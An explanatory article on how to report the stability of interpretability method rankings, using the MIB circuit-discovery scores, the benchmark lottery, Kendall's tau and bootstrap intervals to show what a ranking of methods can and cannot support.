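# How to report the stability of interpretability method rankings

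## What a ranking of interpretability methods claims

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. They have built many competing methods, which papers and public leaderboards rank by scoring each one on a few tasks. A *ranking claim* is a statement that one method is better than others, or best, in cases beyond the runs already made. The claim is a statistical inference from those runs, and how much evidence it needs depends on what it covers.

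### Methods, scores and some statistical terms

Most rankings of interpretability methods concern three families of methods. One family, *circuit discovery*, searches a model for a circuit, which is a subset of its components and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour, such as working out who received a gift in a sentence about two people. A typical method gives every connection an importance score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

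A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, as a sparse sum of learned features. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept people recognise.

*Feature attribution* assigns credit for a single decision to parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) pointed out that attribution is hard to score because nobody knows which input features matter to a model. Yang therefore trained models on data that fixed the relative importance of features in advance.

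Researchers rank methods using a *score table*, with one row for each method and one column for each combination of task and model. A *task* is a behaviour or dataset on which they score the methods. Columns that share a task, such as the same questions given to two models, are not independent evidence. Some researchers also repeat the measurement in each cell with several *seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. A seed can control the training of a network, the sampling of prompts or the scoring, and an average over seeds accounts only for the randomness those seeds control.

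A *standard deviation* measures how far values typically lie from their mean. A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the data by a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), for example, the attribution method XRAI beat LIME with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, while the difference between GradCAM and a smoothed form of integrated gradients had a p-value of 0.156. Ranking either of the latter two methods above the other may reflect noise. Even the result for XRAI and LIME applies only to the data tested. More images of the same sort would lower the p-value further but wouldn't show whether the result holds on a different dataset.

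*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns against comparing two methods by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap, because methods with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly. The comparison should instead use an interval for the difference between the two methods.

### Three claims that share one sentence

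"Method A is the best" can mean at least three things.

A ranking can make a *fixed-task claim* that method A is best on the exact tasks in the table. The only uncertainty is then noise in each task's scores, since another sample of prompts from the same task, or another seed, might have reversed two close scores. Using plenty of prompts and repeating the runs resolves this uncertainty, and adding more tasks would not help.

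A ranking can be a *population claim*, meaning that method A is best on average over a population of tasks and the tasks in the table are a sample from it. This claim requires a defined population and tasks that resemble draws from it. Generalizing beyond the table also adds error, because A's lead over B varies from task to task. If that lead has a standard deviation of *s* between tasks and the table holds *n* independent tasks, the standard error of the average lead is at least about *s*/√*n*. Adding prompts to each task or running the same tasks on another model does not lower this minimum, because *n* counts only tasks.

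A ranking can also be a *next-task claim* that method A will probably be best on the one task the reader cares about. A high average does not establish this. Suppose A scores 3 on a third of tasks and 1 on the rest, while B always scores 1.2. A has the better average (1.67), but B scores higher on two-thirds of the tasks. Supporting a next-task claim therefore requires the spread of A's ranks over many tasks, and the reader's task must come from the same population as those tasks.

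Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, distinguish a model's rank on observed tasks from its rank on new ones. For each observed task, they compute a *rank confidence interval*, a range of ranks that covers the model's true rank on that task with a stated probability. For the leaderboard as a whole, they compute a *rank prediction interval*, which covers the model's rank on a new task from the same population. More data narrows a confidence interval but may not narrow the prediction interval, because measuring a model more precisely doesn't make its performance more consistent across tasks. Their example is TabArena, a leaderboard of prediction models for tabular data, which publishes confidence intervals around each model's rating. Those intervals bound the model's average performance over the leaderboard's datasets, not its likely rank on a new dataset.

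*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction at the level of questions instead of tasks. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently.

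### MIB's circuit track

The most developed score table for circuit discovery comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced with two tracks. One track compares ways of finding a specific concept inside a model's activations, and there SAE features did no better than the model's raw neurons. The other compares circuit discovery methods on four tasks:

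- Indirect object identification (IOI): the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".
- Arithmetic: addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA): four-option questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt.
- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC): grade-school science questions with four options, in an Easy and a Challenge set.

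The four main models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A fifth, small model has a known circuit, which serves as the ground truth for one column.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark keeps only model-task pairs in which the model reaches at least 75% accuracy, because a circuit for a behaviour the model lacks would mean little. The benchmark also excludes Gemma and Qwen from arithmetic because they split numbers into single digits. That leaves eleven columns: four for IOI, three for MCQA, two for ARC Easy, and one each for arithmetic and ARC Challenge. These columns cover only four tasks, two of which (MCQA and ARC) share a format, so they provide less evidence than eleven separate tasks would.

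Each prompt is paired with a fixed *counterfactual* prompt. In one IOI prompt, Nick and John are at a car dealership, and the text ends just before naming the person Nick offers a nail to, so the correct next word is "John". In the counterfactual, a third person, Bob, offers the nail instead. To test a circuit, the evaluator runs the model on the original prompt but replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from the counterfactual. If the circuit is responsible for the model's output, that output should hardly change.

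Researchers find circuits on a training set, tune settings on a validation set, and can check progress on a public test set. The official score comes from a private test set that only the leaderboard's operators can see. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test prompts. Each test set has 1,000 prompts for IOI, 1,000 per operation for arithmetic, 1,188 for ARC Easy, 586 for ARC Challenge, and 50 for MCQA. Three of the eleven columns are scored on those 50 MCQA prompts.

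The scores start from *faithfulness*. Let *m* be the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the original prompt's right answer and for the counterfactual's. For a circuit *C*, the full model *N* and the empty circuit ∅,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. A method can produce circuits of any size, so Mueller and colleagues integrate over size, with *C_k* the circuit that keeps a proportion *k* of the model's connections:

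$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and full-model behaviour, and lower is better. If the curve never rises above 1, the two scores add up to 1. It often does rise above 1, because leaving out components that work against the right answer can make a circuit favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. This overshoot improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. Mueller and colleagues also build different circuits for the two scores, keeping the connections with the highest signed importance for CPR and those with the highest absolute importance for CMD.

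In practice, CPR is computed by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to 100%, and joining the points with straight lines. Most of these sizes are small and close together, so circuits with at least 20% of the connections carry 85% of the weight in the final score, and circuits with 1% or fewer carry about 1.4%. The complete model, where faithfulness is 1 for every method, carries a quarter of the weight. A method whose circuits have zero faithfulness at every smaller size therefore still gets a CPR of 0.25. The control that assigns importance scores at random gets between 0.25 and 0.32.

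### The scores

Six methods have both a CPR and a CMD score in all eleven columns. They all estimate how much *m* would change if one component took its counterfactual value. Measuring this exactly requires a separate run for every connection, so they approximate it with gradients.

- **EAP (CF)**, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in a connection's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of *m*.
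- **EAP (mean)** does the same with an average activation in place of the counterfactual one.
- **EAP-IG-inputs** averages the gradient over five steps between the two prompts' input embeddings, which improves the approximation.
- **EAP-IG-activations** takes those steps between the activations themselves, layer by layer, and takes longer to run.
- **NAP (CF)** scores single neurons instead of connections.
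- **NAP-IG (CF)** is NAP with gradients averaged over several steps.

CPR, higher is better, from Arad and colleagues (this table and the next two lay the grid on its side, with a line for each of the eleven columns and the methods across the top):

| Task and model | EAP (mean) | EAP (CF) | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | NAP (CF) | NAP-IG (CF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.29 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
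| IOI, Qwen | 0.71 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.68 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 | 0.30 | 1.52 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.98 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.29 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| MCQA, Gemma | 0.33 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.71 |
| MCQA, Llama | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.69 | 1.87 |
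| ARC Easy, Gemma | 0.26 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.01 | 1.53 |
| ARC Easy, Llama | 0.34 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

CMD, lower is better, from Mueller and colleagues:

| Task and model | EAP (mean) | EAP (CF) | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | NAP (CF) | NAP-IG (CF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
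| IOI, Qwen | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| MCQA, Gemma | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| MCQA, Llama | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
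| ARC Easy, Gemma | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ARC Easy, Llama | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task added newer entries. BlackboxNLP is a workshop on interpreting language models, and in a shared task the organisers set one problem and teams submit competing solutions. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and Arad and colleagues print the best of them. Only three columns were mandatory, and most entries have CPR scores for no others (a dash marks a missing score):

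| Task and model | P-Ens | S-Ens | Hybrid-Ens | ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping | IPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 2.11 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| IOI, Qwen | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| IOI, Gemma | – | – | – | 3.01 | – |
| IOI, Llama | – | – | – | 2.39 | – |
| Arithmetic, Llama | – | – | – | 1.04 | – |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| MCQA, Gemma | – | – | – | 1.70 | – |
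| MCQA, Llama | – | – | – | 1.22 | – |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | – | – | – | 1.63 | – |
| ARC Easy, Llama | – | – | – | – | – |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | – | – | – | – | – |

The three "Ens" entries are ensembles by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. P-Ens averages the scores of EAP and both EAP-IG variants, S-Ens starts from EAP-IG-inputs and uses a slower method to learn which connections to prune, and Hybrid-Ens averages the scores of all four methods. The long-named entry comes from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, who start from EAP-IG scores and change how they use them to pick the circuit. IPE scores whole paths from input to output. Mondorf and colleagues report that Hybrid-Ens has the best overall result on the leaderboard. This is a fixed-task claim about three columns and two tasks. Arad and colleagues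 see no clear winner and think the best method depends on the metric.

Arad and colleagues state in their captions that every score comes from the private test set. The ensemble scores match the private results that Mondorf and colleagues list, but the scores for the older methods match Mueller and colleagues' public results. So comparing Hybrid-Ens's 2.43 with EAP-IG-inputs' 1.85 means comparing scores from two different sets of prompts. This matters little in this column, since EAP-IG-inputs scores 1.89 on the private set.

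### How much the table can carry

Mueller and colleagues use these scores to make all three kinds of claim. They write that EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average on both metrics, which is a fixed-task claim. They expect the benchmark to help researchers conclude which localization methods tend to be best in general, which is a population claim. They also want to use the leaderboard to advise users of interpretability tools on the state of the art, which a user with a new task will read as a next-task claim.

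The arithmetic behind the fixed-task claim is correct. Averaged over the eleven columns, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 1.56, and EAP-IG-activations is second among the six with 1.30. EAP-IG-inputs has only a small lead on CMD, 0.068 against 0.075 for plain EAP (CF), and these averages come from scores with only two decimals.

The table includes no measure of noise. Mueller and colleagues report averaging over seeds only for the random control, which uses three seeds to draw its importance scores. Every other cell holds a single number, with no confidence interval or standard deviation. A later paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), averages its own method's scores over three seeds on the Llama columns but copies the rival scores from Mueller and colleagues, so it compares a mean of three runs with single runs.

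Some evidence suggests that the missing noise is not small. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of prompts from the same task and found that 9.1% of connections changed sign between samples for GPT-2 on IOI, and 6.5% for Qwen on MCQA. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that small changes in the data or the settings produce very different circuits, and they urge researchers to report stability routinely. Neither result measures how far the *ranks* move, and they may move less than the circuits do, because two quite different circuits can earn the same CPR.

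The same method can get different scores in different papers. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 2.49 for their EAP-IG baseline on the public IOI prompts for GPT-2, while Mueller and colleagues report 1.85. For Gemma, the scores are 5.62 and 3.20, respectively. Part of the reason may be that Nikankin and colleagues assemble the circuit with a greedy search, while Mueller and colleagues mostly take the top-scoring connections. The difference on GPT-2 is 0.64, much larger than the 0.03 between EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations in the table's IOI column for GPT-2. Mondorf and colleagues also say they could not precisely reproduce the baselines.

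In the ARC Challenge column, EAP-IG-inputs has the highest CPR on the public test set, 0.98, but only 0.31 on the private one, barely above the random control. Information flow routes, which scores 0.24 on the public prompts, comes first on the private ones with 0.47. Chance in the choice of prompts seems an unlikely explanation with 586 of them in each set, especially as the CMD of EAP-IG-inputs is 0.22 on both. A change or an error somewhere in the evaluation looks more plausible. Either way, a fixed-task claim about that column depends on which test set is used.

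The choice of tasks makes a population claim hard to support. Mueller and colleagues picked two tasks because interpretability researchers had studied them extensively (IOI and arithmetic) and two because researchers had not (MCQA and ARC). Those reasons are sensible, but they do not define a population that the four tasks sample, and other tasks might have produced a different winner. The next-task claim has the same problem, and it also needs a range of ranks for each method, which the benchmark does not give.

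No interpretability benchmark appears to report such ranges as of December 2026. The closest work is on feature attribution. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports 95% confidence intervals around its methods' scores on 565 test images, and *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) merges rankings from many combinations of model, dataset and evaluation protocol into one. Researchers studying other leaderboards have computed intervals on the ranks themselves. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for language models by repeatedly resampling the leaderboard's tasks and reranking the models, and Neuhof and Benjamini tested their intervals on TabArena and on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions for language models.

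## How the order of methods changes from task to task

A table of scores by task gives some evidence of whether its ranking would hold on other tasks. If the methods rank in a similar order on every task in the table, they will probably do so on another task of the same kind. If the order varies between tasks, the top method may depend on which tasks the researchers happened to include.

### The benchmark lottery

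Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, gave this dependence its name. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers judge a method by its total score on a few benchmarks that their field accepts as standard.
2. The field's goals do not single out those benchmarks. Other tasks would have been as reasonable, and habit and peer review helped to settle the choice.
3. The order of the methods changes when the tasks change.
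4. So a method can look best because the accepted tasks happen to suit it, even if it is no better in general.

They add that early winners attract more follow-up research and tuning, so an early win due to luck can influence a field for a long time. Readers can doubt a particular ranking without accepting this claim.

Their evidence for the second premise comes from GLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Every highly cited paper they checked on improving pretrained language models used it. Seven of the eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which favours architectures that compare texts directly. Interpretability researchers also return to the same tasks, such as IOI, and Mueller and colleagues warn that this can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions".

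The third premise is empirical, and Dehghani and colleagues tested it on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks. They averaged the scores of about 55 models over every subset of the tasks and ranked the models for each subset. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different top-three orders.

Other benchmarks gave similar results. On a set of 19 image tasks, 12 of the 32 models came first on at least one task. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, BigBird has the best average but does not come first on any single task. Dropping one task from the average puts a different model first in two of the four cases that Dehghani and colleagues report.

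The count of top-three orders makes the rankings look less stable than they are. Fifty-five models allow 157,410 possible top-three orders, and swapping two nearly equal models in second and third place is enough to create a new one. Near-ties are likely because many of the models are variants of one architecture, and the test does not separate changes caused by the tasks from changes caused by noise. The number of different winners, six out of 55 models, is more informative. Two random four-task subsets also share two tasks on average, which makes their rankings more alike than rankings from separate tasks would be.

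There are limits to how much the choice of tasks can change a ranking. Dehghani and colleagues show eleven task combinations for a smaller group of architectures, and three of those architectures never reach the top five. They conclude that benchmarks are fairly good at filtering out methods that do poorly on most tasks. The difficulty is mostly in choosing among the good methods.

### When a changed order is information

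One might object that different tasks measure different things, so a method's rank may change because it is better at some tasks than at others. A user would want to know about that difference.

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, give examples. They built a search tool that collects test questions on a chosen topic from more than 20 benchmark suites. They then ranked eight language models on the collected questions and compared the result with the ranking from an existing benchmark for the same topic. Some of the rankings were partly reversed, and reading the questions suggested three reasons:

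- **Different scoring.** On Hinduism, one benchmark asks factual multiple-choice questions while another asks for the most plausible continuation of a text.
- **Different skills under one label.** "Solving puzzles" covers both counting coloured objects in a row and helping someone with a crossword.
- **Recall versus use.** One programming question asks for a short function, while another asks about handling a coding interview.

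These differences are real, and averaging across tasks would hide them. Dehghani and colleagues make the related point that an average favours well-rounded methods, which may not be what a user with one task needs.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't support the claim that one method is best. If the order depends on the task, an accurate report gives a separate ranking for each kind of task. A claim about the population of tasks then requires stating how common each kind is, and a claim about the reader's next task requires stating which kind it belongs to.

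A report also has to show that the change is real. A real difference between tasks should reappear with new prompts and seeds, whereas a chance reversal usually will not. MIB offers partial evidence. Ranked by CPR, EAP-IG-inputs comes first on IOI for all four models (tied on Qwen), while NAP-IG comes first on MCQA for both Gemma and Llama. The same reversal in two models suggests a real difference. But NAP-IG does not come first on MCQA for Qwen, and all three models tested on MCQA were given the same 50 test prompts, so an unusual sample of prompts could have affected all three results.

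### Kendall's tau

*Kendall's tau*, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, measures how well two rankings agree. Take every pair of methods. The pair is *concordant* if both rankings put the same method ahead, and *discordant* if they put different methods ahead. With *n* methods there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If *C* of them are concordant and *D* are discordant,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

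Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Without ties, the share of method pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.5 means the rankings agree on three-quarters of the pairs.

Here are the six methods in order of CPR in three of MIB's columns:

| Place | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Llama | MCQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-inputs | NAP-IG (CF) |
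| 2 | EAP-IG-activations | EAP-IG-activations | NAP (CF) |
| 3 | EAP (CF) | EAP (mean) | EAP-IG-inputs |
| 4 | NAP-IG (CF) | EAP (CF) | EAP (CF) |
| 5 | EAP (mean) | NAP-IG (CF) | EAP-IG-activations |
| 6 | NAP (CF) | NAP (CF) | EAP (mean) |

Between IOI on GPT-2 and IOI on Llama, EAP (mean) moves from fifth to third, passing NAP-IG and EAP (CF), while the other five methods keep their relative order. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 2 are discordant and 13 are concordant, so tau is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73.

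The order changes much more between IOI on GPT-2 and MCQA on Llama. NAP-IG moves above three methods (EAP-IG-inputs, EAP-IG-activations and EAP (CF)). NAP moves above those three and EAP (mean). EAP (CF) also moves above EAP-IG-activations. That makes 8 discordant pairs and 7 concordant ones, so tau is −1/15, or −0.07. Knowing the order on IOI for GPT-2 would not help predict the order on MCQA for Llama.

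This comparison changes both the task and the model, so by itself it cannot show which one caused the disagreement. Comparing IOI with MCQA on Llama alone gives 5 concordant and 10 discordant pairs, a tau of −0.33, so the switch from GPT-2 to Llama does not explain the disagreement.

Tied scores need a correction. On IOI for Qwen, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations both score 1.63, so the pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The tie-corrected version, *tau-b*, leaves tied pairs out of the denominator:

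$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_1)(P - T_2)}},$$

where *P* is the total number of pairs and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. Between IOI on GPT-2 and IOI on Qwen there are 9 concordant pairs, 5 discordant ones and 1 tie. Plain tau is 4/15 = 0.27, and tau-b is 4/√(15 × 14) = 0.28. The correction matters more when scores have few decimals, as in MIB's CMD table, where three methods tie at 0.03 on IOI for GPT-2.

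Across the 55 pairs of the eleven CPR columns, tau-b averages 0.40. Sharing a task raises agreement only a little, from an average of 0.37 for the 43 pairs with different tasks to 0.49 for the twelve pairs with the same task (counting ARC Easy and ARC Challenge as one task). All six methods rank in exactly the same order for IOI on GPT-2 and arithmetic on Llama, even though these columns share neither task nor model. Tau-b is only 0.28 between MCQA on Qwen and MCQA on Llama, which share all their prompts.

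The choice of score affects the order of methods at least as much as the choice of task. The tau-b between IOI on GPT-2 and MCQA on Llama is −0.07 by CPR and 0.60 by CMD. Between the two Llama columns, it is −0.33 by CPR and 0.75 by CMD. On MCQA on Llama, NAP and NAP-IG rank highest by CPR, which rewards circuits for overshooting the full model, but last by CMD, which penalises overshoot. Much of the apparent difference between tasks is therefore a difference in how much the circuits overshoot on each task. Reports that give a tau between tasks should compute it for both scores.

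### How little a few methods can show

If two rankings of four methods are unrelated, all 24 possible orders of one are equally likely given the other. Only one order matches perfectly, but a two-sided test also counts the exact reversal, so even perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. With four methods, a two-sided test therefore cannot reach the usual 5% threshold.

| Methods | Possible orders | Two-sided p-value of perfect agreement |
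|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 |

With six methods, the agreement between two rankings is significant at the 5% level only if they differ on at most one pair of methods, which means a tau of at least 13/15 (0.87). The two IOI columns differ on two pairs, for a tau of 0.73. Of the 720 possible orders, 20 have at most two discordant pairs, so the two-sided p-value is 40/720, or 0.056.

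Even a significant tau would show only that the rankings agree better than chance, which most readers of a leaderboard already assume. They want to know whether tau is close to 1, and a p-value against zero doesn't show that.

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows how to interpret rankings with very few entries. It compares three language models under many combinations of prompt template, decoding setting, number of worked examples and scoring rule. Two random orders of three models would differ 83% of the time and have an average tau of 0, so the paper compares the observed rate of changed orders with 83% rather than zero. On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible orders appeared among the 48 combinations, so an evaluator could have obtained any ranking by choosing among defensible settings.

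Tau also depends on which methods are in the table. MIB's random control scores 0.25 on IOI for both GPT-2 and Llama and comes last each time. Adding it to the six methods creates six more concordant pairs and raises tau from 0.73 to 0.81 without changing the order of the six. Replacing EAP (mean) in the original six with information flow routes, another of MIB's baselines, raises tau from 0.73 to 0.87. It is easy to get a high tau by including methods that everyone already knows are bad, so a report should list the methods it compares and leave out the controls.

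### Noise and the ceiling on agreement

Noise pulls tau towards zero even when the methods have exactly the same true order on both tasks. Suppose that a run puts a given pair of methods in the correct order with probability *p*. Two independent runs agree on that pair if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The pair's expected contribution to tau is the probability of agreement minus the probability of disagreement, which works out as

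$$2\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] - 1 = (2p-1)^2.$$

If two tasks have the same true order of methods, and each measurement independently orders every pair correctly 90% of the time, the expected tau between the two measured rankings is only 0.64. At 80% it is 0.36. A low tau may therefore mean that the order of methods differs between the tasks, or only that both measurements are noisy.

Repeating each task separates the two explanations. The repeated runs should redraw everything that chance could have changed: the prompts used to find the circuits, the test prompts, and the seeds for any random step in training or scoring. The tau between two such runs of one task shows how well that task agrees with itself. If the runs are independent, the expected tau between two tasks cannot exceed the geometric mean of their self-agreements:

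$$E[\tau_{12}] \le \sqrt{E[\tau_{11}]\,E[\tau_{22}]}.$$

If repeated runs agree at 0.64 on one task and 0.81 on the other, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a ceiling of 0.72 on the tau between the tasks. An observed tau of 0.70 would be about as high as it could be, and the tasks might well have the same true order. An observed tau of 0.20 would point to a real difference. The MIB table has one number per cell, so it gives no estimate of this ceiling for any column.

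Diddee and colleagues estimate a ceiling for tau by drawing a sample from the existing benchmark, as large as their set of collected questions, and comparing its ranking of the eight models with the full benchmark's. They average over 50 draws and subtract the tau for the collected questions. A large difference suggests that the questions measure something else. But this difference is a little too large, because the ceiling compares a small sample with the full benchmark that contains it, while the tau they subtract compares two small samples, which would agree less even if both came from the same benchmark. The correlations between samples of equal size, which they report as a check, are a better ceiling.

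A single tau also doesn't show which pairs are uncertain. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested whether small samples of questions from large benchmarks rank language models in the same order as the full benchmarks. They grouped pairs of models by their difference in full-benchmark accuracy and looked for the smallest difference at which a sample ranked pairs correctly at least 80% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam-style questions, no method of choosing ten questions met this standard for models 3.5 points apart. With 25 questions, 51% of comparisons among models of similar size fell below the standard. Separating models with similar scores often took 250 questions.

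These numbers apply only to accuracy, but the same analysis can be done for CPR. A circuit discovery paper could group pairs of methods by the gap in their scores and report, for each size of gap, how often a fresh sample of prompts preserves the order. Readers could then judge whether a lead of 0.03, like that of EAP-IG-inputs over EAP-IG-activations on IOI for GPT-2, is large enough to trust.

### Overlapping tasks

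Comparing one task's ranking with the ranking from the whole benchmark gives a tau that is too high, because the task is part of the benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues report that the eight SuperGLUE tasks have an average tau of 0.648 with the total score. Even if scores on the eight tasks were unrelated, with normal distributions and equal spread, each task's correlation with the average would be 1/√8 ≈ 0.35, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.23.

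Shared tasks also raise the agreement between subsets. Under the same assumptions, two four-task subsets that share two tasks would have a tau of 0.33, and two that share three would have 0.54. A researcher who drops one task at a time and finds high agreement with the original ranking has mostly compared results from the same tasks.

Comparing rankings from separate tasks gives a better test of stability. In MIB, ranking methods by their average CPR over the four IOI columns gives an order that agrees with the eleven-column average at a tau of 0.87, but the eleven columns include the IOI ones. Against the average of the other seven columns, tau is 0.73. EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations rank first and second in both the IOI average and the seven-column average, which is better evidence for their position than the overlapping comparison.

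### Where the swaps happen

Swapping two adjacent methods lowers tau by the same amount at the top of a ranking as at the bottom. On IOI for GPT-2, EAP-IG-inputs leads second-place EAP-IG-activations by 0.03, and EAP (mean) leads last-place NAP by 0.01. Reversing either pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.87, but only reversing the top pair would change which method a reader picks.

Tau also ignores the size of the gaps between methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, an October 2026 paper on circuit discovery, makes this point about a related measure, how often faithfulness ranks the worse of two candidate circuits higher. It reports how serious those mistakes are as well as how many there are. A few reversals between circuits of very different quality can do more harm than many reversals between circuits that are nearly equal.

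In MIB's table, a higher tau between two columns doesn't always mean a smaller loss from reusing the first column's best method on the second. Suppose a researcher picks EAP-IG-inputs because it ranks first on IOI for GPT-2. On IOI for Qwen, the tau with the original column is only 0.28, but the researcher loses nothing by reusing the method because it ties for first place. On ARC Easy for Gemma, tau is higher, at 0.55, yet the method's CPR is 0.17 below the best score (1.53 against 1.70). On MCQA for Llama, it is 0.82 below (1.05 against 1.87). This loss is more useful than tau for someone choosing a method, and calculating it takes one subtraction per column.

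### Reporting tau with an interval

*RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) is a good model for reporting agreement between rankings. It ranks 16 systems for document parsing, the task of turning images of pages into structured text, on one benchmark of 1,355 pages while varying one part of the evaluation at a time. For each change, it reports tau along with the share of pairs that reverse and the *top-k churn*, which is the share of the top *k* systems that drop out of the top *k*. Churn measures changes at the top of the ranking that tau misses.

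| What changed | Tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring formula (least similar two of three) | 0.70 | 0.46 to 0.87 |
| Digital pages or scans of the same pages | 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Page type (average over 36 pairs of types) | 0.48 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Page layout (average over 10 pairs of layouts) | 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.69 |
| Method of matching text to the reference, and the reference's format (lowest pair) | 0.23 | −0.28 to 0.70 |

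The page-type result is the closest match to a change of task. The nine page types share no pages, so overlap cannot inflate the agreement between their rankings. Agreement was lowest between academic papers and research reports, at 0.07, even though both are dense text. The system dots.ocr ranked first on the whole benchmark but tenth on academic papers. Replacing the pages with scans of them changed the rankings less, but still moved dots.ocr from first to sixth.

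The intervals come from a *bootstrap*, which redraws the data with replacement many times and recomputes the result each time. Afolabi and Lee redrew the 16 systems 2,000 times. Their intervals estimate how much tau might change with a different set of similar systems. The nine page types stay the same in every redraw, so the interval around 0.48 does not show how the systems would rank on a tenth type. For the reversal rates, they redrew pages, which accounts for noise in the sample of pages but again keeps the page types fixed. Neither kind of interval supports claims about new tasks, which would require redrawing the tasks too.

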